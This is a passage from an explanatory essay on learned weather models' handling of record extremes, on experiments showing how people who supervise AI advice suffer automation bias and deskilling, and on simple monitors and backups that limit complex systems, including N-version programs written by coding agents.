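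Two other findings suggest that averaging is only part of the explanation. The atmosphere is harder to predict further ahead, so averaging should harm long-range forecasts most, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times. They also raised or lowered each model's forecasts by an adjustable amount, which should help a model that is merely too cautious, and HRES still separated record days from other days better. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two studies in which learned forecasts, after statistical adjustment, contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones. They claim only that the choice of comparison explains some of the reported weakness.

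### Probabilistic forecasts of the heat of 2022

Weather services usually get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model's calculations. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed 43 degrees, the forecast probability of exceeding that temperature is 20%. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures throughout 2022, at lead times of 12 hours to 5 days. They defined records in nearly the same way as Zhang and colleagues, but separately for each hour of the day, so unusually hot nights also counted.

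The comparison also included a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, because weather services rarely publish the raw one. The correction requires no further knowledge of meteorology. For each place and lead time, it uses forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to calculate how far off the ensemble's average usually was and how much wider its spread should have been, then applies the same adjustments to the 2022 forecasts.

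| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The ranges in the first column cover different lead times, and the other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for no record. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the record happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a model can't get a good score by always predicting records.

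In about two in five cases, none of the raw physics ensemble's 50 members was as hot as the record. The correction removed most of these misses, so much of the problem was that the members were too cool and too similar, which can be fixed without better physics. But the corrected ensemble forecast about 39% more records than occurred. The learned ensembles missed about as few records as the corrected ensemble without forecasting too many, and their probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated. WeatherNext 2 has 64 members and WeatherGen has 56, so each has a slightly better chance of including a very hot one, but the Brier scores account for the difference in size.

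London passed its previous July record on 19 July 2022. Even 12 hours beforehand, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a lower temperature than the city reached, while the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it. In Paris, all the ensembles captured the heat. In Brussels, the learned ensembles' forecasts were at first too hot, and the physics ensemble's were too cool throughout.

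### Which temperatures count as records

Wessel and colleagues mostly judged the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. Zhang and colleagues mainly defined records using ERA5, an older and coarser ECMWF reconstruction of past weather. The two data sets differ widely on extremes. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both, partly because the finer analysis includes more detail in mountains and along coasts.

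WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 lost most of their advantage when judged by ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, and the physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. Both learned models had received their final training on the operational analysis, so they reproduced its quirks. An earlier version of WeatherGen's underlying model, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics ensemble of the same year when judged by ERA5, but was the worst of all when judged by the operational analysis.

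To settle this, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles' Brier scores for records were again better than the raw physics ensemble's, by 7% to 10% at three days and by 16% to 19% at three and a half days, when it was daytime in most places. Still, 50% to 52% of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a cell tens of kilometres wide can't show how hot one spot gets, but they still matter to anyone who issues heat warnings for a town.

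Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because these models learn from the same history. The models did better than expected on heat in 2022, but this doesn't prove that they can extrapolate. The records only go up to 2017, and the learned models' final training probably included some later weather. A temperature that is unprecedented in London is also common in hotter places.

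### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes fairly little compute to train. The data covered 1979 to 2015, and they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each dataset to account for chance differences in training.

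They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour in one day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts of Lee from networks trained with strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. Results for the other storms were similar. The networks trained without strong storms predicted weakening whenever a cyclone began the forecast stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data.

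The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. The theorems on rare transitions allow the same kind of gap. An emergency manager would have received a forecast of a moderate storm with no sign that it was unreliable.

Two further versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better on strong cyclones in that ocean, so the networks had applied some of what they learned from cyclones in the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics were in all the training data but didn't help, presumably because they get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from warm, moist air.

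Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones, the gradient-wind balance:

g × dZ/dr = V² / r + f × V

Here V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, g is the strength of gravity, f depends on the latitude and the Earth's rotation, and Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure, which must balance the outward forces on the circling air. The strong cyclones in ERA5 obeyed this law, but in the forecasts the two sides didn't match within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even for networks trained on all the data. Those networks still forecast strong cyclones fairly well, just as the network that predicted orbits did so without a usable law of gravity. So adding the law might not be enough to make the other networks extrapolate.

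The experiment covers one early model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other learned models because they are trained in much the same way, but testing this would require retraining larger models from scratch, which would be very expensive.

### Dubai's rain

A later test used a real storm. In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The maximum for that area in the learned models' training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

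The training data for GraphCast and AIFS contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so the models did not have to extrapolate, even though the storm was new to Dubai. The researchers trained GraphCast further with the rainfall of those storms capped at 30 millimetres and Dubai's own history unchanged. The new version still forecast the right winds and pressures for April 2024, but only slightly more than 30 millimetres of rain. The researchers use the term "translocation" for the original model's use of storms in other places to forecast one that was new to Dubai.

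This is good evidence that GraphCast shares what it learns between regions, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. The model learned from capped data, which falsely showed that storms of this kind never bring much more than 30 millimetres. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem, because removing storms doesn't misrepresent those that remain.

GraphCast also underpredicted rainfall from storms well within the range of its training data. For five storms that each brought over 90 millimetres in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60, although the training data included a storm with 126. FuXi forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 one day ahead. It could therefore forecast heavier rain when the outcome was less uncertain, which fits Wessel and colleagues' point about averaging.

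These results mean that a forecaster in Dubai can't judge from local history alone whether a coming storm is within such a model's operating domain. The forecaster has to know whether the training data included a similar storm anywhere in the world. Researchers needed a special tracking program to find the storms that resembled Dubai's.

### Wind, cold and starting conditions

Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, so Zhang and colleagues' results for cold and wind records have yet to be tested in a similar way with probabilistic models. The best evidence on wind comes from tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on 178 cyclones. For the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the location better than the physics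 ensemble about 90% of the time. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the physics ensemble's winds stayed within 10% of the reference data on average.

FGN did reproduce the link between stronger winds and lower pressure. Their rank correlation was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data, even though its training scored each variable separately. This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, since winds can strengthen as pressure falls and still be too weak at every pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues also tested only storms that formed, so their results don't show how often the models would forecast a cyclone that never formed.

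The weak winds may have come partly from the training data, since ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, a newer learned model, was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those the leading operational models made at least a day later. If independent tests confirm this, learned models can forecast the strength of most cyclones well. The result wouldn't show that they can forecast a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, which is what the removal experiment tested.

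None of the learned models in these comparisons works entirely without physics. A forecast has to start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, but weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. ECMWF fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast from its physics-based model. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 start from the resulting estimate, and ERA5 was made in much the same way. The comparisons therefore show that a network can replace the equations for predicting next week's weather from today's, at least for heat, but not that a weather service could do without the physics. Other researchers have built models that forecast directly from observations, but nobody has yet run the tests described here on them. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models side by side.

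## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems

Many plans for using AI in high-stakes settings are based on the idea that a system doesn't have to understand its task as long as a person who does is watching and can overrule it. A forecaster has this role when a physics-based and a learned weather model disagree and she has to decide which to believe. Boeing relied on the pilots of the 737 MAX in this way, and Uber relied on the operator in Tempe. Accident reports can't show how often such supervisors succeed, but experimenters can deliberately give them wrong answers and count how many they catch.

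Catching mistakes isn't enough, because a supervisor can also overrule answers that were right. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors she corrects, and w the share of right answers she changes to wrong ones. Then

share wrong after supervision = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 10 wrong. A radiologist corrects 8 of the 10 but also changes 2% of the 990 right answers to wrong ones, so about 22 scans end up wrong, more than twice as many as without her. She would reduce the number of errors only if she changed fewer than about 0.8% of the right answers. If the system were wrong only once in 1,000 scans, the limit would be 0.08%, so a more accurate system is harder to improve on. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and she may still be worth having if she removes missed tumours and adds only needless second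 scans.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists saw problems with this arrangement long before machine learning. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants where computers were taking over from human operators. She starts from the observation that designers consider operators unreliable and automate whatever they can. The designers then leave operators the tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate, and expect them to watch the computer and step in when it fails.

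People who take over from an automated system need skills that they don't practice while watching it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Operators also forget what they know about the plant if they rarely use it, and new operators can't learn it properly in a classroom. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

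They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer may have no time for this. People who haven't been controlling a process are slower to notice that it has gone wrong, and less able to fix it, than people who have. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

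Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. The computer may also compensate for a developing fault, which keeps the fault hidden until the computer can no longer compensate.

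Bainbridge's last point applies most directly to AI. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, then asks the operators to check those decisions. They can't repeat the computer's work in time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decision may not be good enough to check it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a blood test can confirm a surprising diagnosis.

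Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators help less with faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended using them to teach general strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Some failures happen too fast for a person to help. She thought engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide a reliable automatic response to such failures and the consequences would be unacceptable. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

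Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment. An AI system that advises a nurse also differs from a computer that runs a plant, because the nurse still looks at each patient's data and makes each decision. One might therefore expect the nurse to stay engaged.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested this with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten real cases from intensive care and rated how worried they were about each patient. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the scale ran from 0 to 10, and participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory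 results. They worked under four conditions:

- without AI
- with a percentage giving the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- with both the percentage and the annotations

The researchers chose cases on which the AI's predictions ranged from very good to very bad. They measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

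A loss can exceed 100%, as an invented example shows. Suppose that nurses without AI rate their worry about emergencies 4 points higher, on average, than their worry about patients who are in no danger. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, and a 100% loss closes it. After a 120% loss, the nurses are on average 0.8 points more worried about the patients who are in no danger.

Neither the nurses nor the AI did better on every case, and the AI did badly on some that nurses found easy without it. The participants couldn't be counted on to overrule the AI on those cases, because they didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. A misleading prediction led them to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly.

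Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data didn't support the prediction. On their own, the annotations had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Rayo blamed the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away". If he is right, a less striking display might reduce both the harm from wrong predictions and the benefit from correct ones.

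How much this matters in a hospital depends on how often the AI is badly wrong. If every prediction were either the best kind, with a gain of about 60%, or the worst kind, with a loss of about 108%, the AI would have to be at its best in about 64% of cases to break even. Most real predictions fall in between, and a good system should be at its worst only rarely. However, an average can hide a few disasters, so the researchers want hospitals to test people and AI together and to report the good, mediocre and bad cases separately.

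Nearly all the participants were students, who may be easier to mislead than experienced nurses, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The participants also couldn't look at the patient in person.

People may also misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. AI Frontiers mentions a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers using AI tools took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster.

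A 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group found a similar pattern in office work. Researchers gave some of the consultants GPT-4. Those who had it did most tasks faster and better than those who didn't, but they were less likely to be right on a task chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks current models get wrong.

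### Doctors and automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on it among doctors. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. They believed an AI system had suggested the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

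| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions may have widened each gap by helping the radiologists, so the table doesn't show how much worse they did after wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient.

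A smaller experiment did make that comparison for cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. Their median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

The problem may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally in both cases. But one company's model can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals.

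Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group received the model's unaltered advice, and the other received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

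Explanations don't reliably prevent automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made accurate decisions about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made people much less accurate than they were without help. Automation bias was stronger when the advice was harder to verify.

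Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They tried to tell which of the doctors' notes were written with the chatbot's involvement, and did little better than guessing. The two sets of notes also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. So doctors don't always adopt what a model tells them. But the notes would look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot completely, so the result doesn't show that they were catching its mistakes.

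### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used. The best-known evidence for this in medical AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage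 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The decline might also reflect other differences between the two periods, such as different patients or seasonal variation in detection rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon called the study the first to present real-world data that might indicate a loss of skill from using AI in colonoscopy.

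Its authors replied, in comments published by The Hospitalist, that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. This makes it less likely that one unusual clinic produced the result. They also pointed out that the decline was larger in centres with higher detection rates at the start. That is less persuasive, because a centre that has three unusually good months by chance will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

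A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth on the colon's lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

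| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI significantly helped only the inexperienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

This trial gives good reason to doubt that a loss of skill is inevitable, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors had, on average, about a year and a half of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also counted different things. Doctors who had stopped looking carefully for the smallest growths could still have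 done well on the Norwegian measure, yet much of the benefit of AI in an earlier randomised trial came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. Pedersen and colleagues had no separate control group, so changes over time could have affected their results too.

### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects people who, unlike experienced doctors, are still learning their skills. They worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant able to produce the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

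The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to supervise an AI that writes code. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The programmers without AI made more mistakes while working, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that these programmers learned from fixing them.

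Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
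| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked it a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have scored higher whichever way they worked. Even so, the first and fourth groups make a striking comparison, because they worked in nearly the same way except that the first group went on to ask about the code they had received. The programmers also took the quiz immediately after the task, so the results don't show whether the gap would last.

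Other studies find a similar pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the last round. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to teams at two elite contests. One explanation is that people who use AI to practise more effectively are more likely to reach such contests than people who use it instead of practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI often improves people's immediate results while leaving their unaided ability the same or worse, depending on how the tool works. It doesn't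 claim that AI is already damaging learning on a large scale.

An employer can't tell from AI-assisted work who has learned the job, because a programmer who understands the code and one who doesn't may hand in the same program. A hospital that expects its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes would have to test them with the AI switched off. Sánchez proposes regular audits of this kind.

### When people do better with help

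The largest trials favour AI assistance. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They also had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which can indicate that radiologists missed more dangerous cancers, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large hidden harm unlikely. The rate of false alarms was the same. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

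These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Those experiments deliberately include a lot of wrong advice, so they measure how people respond to errors but not how often errors occur in practice. A screening trial measures the combined effect of the AI's good and bad advice. Some Swedish radiologists probably missed cancers because the AI hadn't marked them, but they found more than enough others to make up for it.

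Neither trial tested the AI alone, so they show that AI improved the doctors' results but not whether the doctors improved the AI's. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could then tell when to overrule it.

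People can also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them, as in a trial of diagnosis with GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers didn't test either explanation. Written cases also suit a language model, as exam questions do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have had training or the software is designed for collaboration.

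Sánchez suggests that people benefit most when the task is narrow and the AI's output is easy to check. In colonoscopy, the AI highlights a spot that the doctor can assess within seconds. Checking a language model's fluent diagnosis may take nearly as much thought as making one. This difference would explain why automation bias was stronger when advice was harder to verify, though no trial has compared the two kinds of output directly.

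A radiologist can easily check a well-designed mark that an AI has put on an image. But to find a cancer that the AI has missed, she has to search the whole image as carefully as if she had no AI, which is the work that hospitals hope to save.

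## Checking and limiting a system that nobody fully understands

Some checks take much less work than searching a scan for missed cancers. The Therac-20's protective circuits, for example, were far simpler than the software they guarded against. Engineers often use this arrangement deliberately, letting a complicated system do the work and putting something much simpler around it to check or limit what it does. People then need to understand only the simple part, provided it covers every way the complicated part could do serious harm.

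### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a version of this idea called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the machine and performs well, but may contain unknown faults. A second controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do. A runtime monitor sits between them, watching the system in use and overriding it when it is about to break a stated limit.

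The engineers first work out the states from which the simple controller could still keep the machine safe. The advanced controller can operate without restriction within those states, and the monitor switches to the simple one just before the machine would leave them. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777. Its main flight-control software was new and complex, but Boeing based the backup on the older 747's control laws and kept the aircraft within conditions that the backup could handle.

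Suppose that a neural network steers a hospital cart, and that the simple controller can only brake. If the cart travels at speed v, loses a metres per second of speed every second when braking, and starts to brake after a delay t, it needs this distance to stop:

v × t + v² / 2a

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a = 1, the stopping distance is 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 metres. The monitor therefore brakes whenever an obstacle is within 2.6 metres, and nobody has to know how the network steers. But 2.6 metres is enough only on a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart needs 4.6 metres and will still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle. The monitor prevents this collision only if someone allowed for wet floors when setting the braking distance.

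The monitor also has to detect the danger. A laser can measure the distance to a wall without any machine learning, but the Uber car in Tempe needed to predict where a person with a bicycle was going, and making such predictions is much of what makes driving difficult. A drug pump can block any dose above a fixed maximum. That stops a dose ten times too large, but not a normal dose of the wrong drug, because the pump would need information about which drug is right for the patient.

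Switching to the simple controller must also be safe in itself. Stopping is an option for a cart in a corridor but not for an aeroplane in mid-air. Needless interventions also have drawbacks, and engineers who want fewer of them may weaken the monitor, as Uber's did when they made the car wait a second before braking.

### Multiplying two small probabilities

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much safety a simple backup adds. The problem came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and it was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and does much less. It might be simple enough to have no design faults, and Littlewood and Rushby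 call such a system "possibly perfect".

Let pA be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and pB the chance that the simple one contains any dangerous design fault. Then

chance that both fail ≤ pA × pB

A complex main system and its simple backup can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, that it fails whenever the main system does. Whether the backup is imperfect depends only on its design, which is the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether the main system will fail on a particular demand, and multiplying the two probabilities is valid. If the main system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a demand and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in a million. By the 3/p rule, testing could establish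 the main system's figure with 3,000 demands, whereas testing the pair directly would take 3 million.

The main system could be a neural network, since the argument depends only on its failure rate. The backup also gives some protection against distribution shift. If conditions change and the network starts failing on 1 demand in 10, the pair still fails on at most 1 in 10,000, as long as the backup's design is also right for the new conditions.

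The weak point is pB, which is judged rather than measured. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, think a claim of perfection can be plausible for a few lines of very thoroughly checked code that do something like compare a sensor reading with a threshold. They point out that even 99% confidence in perfection puts no limit on how bad the program could be if it is imperfect. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the first mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. So engineers should test the simple system too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, have since extended the bound to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

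Some mistakes affect both systems at once, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability C for these and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. In the example, the total is then

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the shared mistakes, so improving either system would hardly help.

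A near-disaster on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 illustrates such a mistake. Two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to move fuel between the tanks. The healthier one was in charge, but one of its faults stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Both the pumping and the warning failed because the design relied on the same wrong definition of a "healthy" fuel computer. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

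### Two systems that nobody understands

It is tempting to apply the same multiplication to two neural networks, each wrong once in 1,000 cases. But nobody can claim that either might be perfect, so the argument doesn't work, and the chance that both fail is

pA × pB + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two find the same cases difficult. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that each network fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails once in 1,000 cases overall. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard cases, which is 1 case in 10,000, and that is 100 times as often as multiplication would suggest.

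The classic evidence that separately written programs can fail together comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson report that the programs were individually very good, and six never failed in a million tests. But on two of the tests, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. Several programmers, asked to check whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not in a computer's limited precision.

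In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI tools in place of the students. They varied the tool, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test.

| Authors of the programs | Programs | Tests on which more than one failed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
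| Students | 27 | 1,255 | about 126 |
| AI coding tools | 48 | 429 | about 115 |

Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single AI-written program failed 387 of the million tests, while a group of three that took the majority answer failed 131. About 68% of all possible groups of three passed every test. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, so a clearer specification might have helped more than adding a fourth program.

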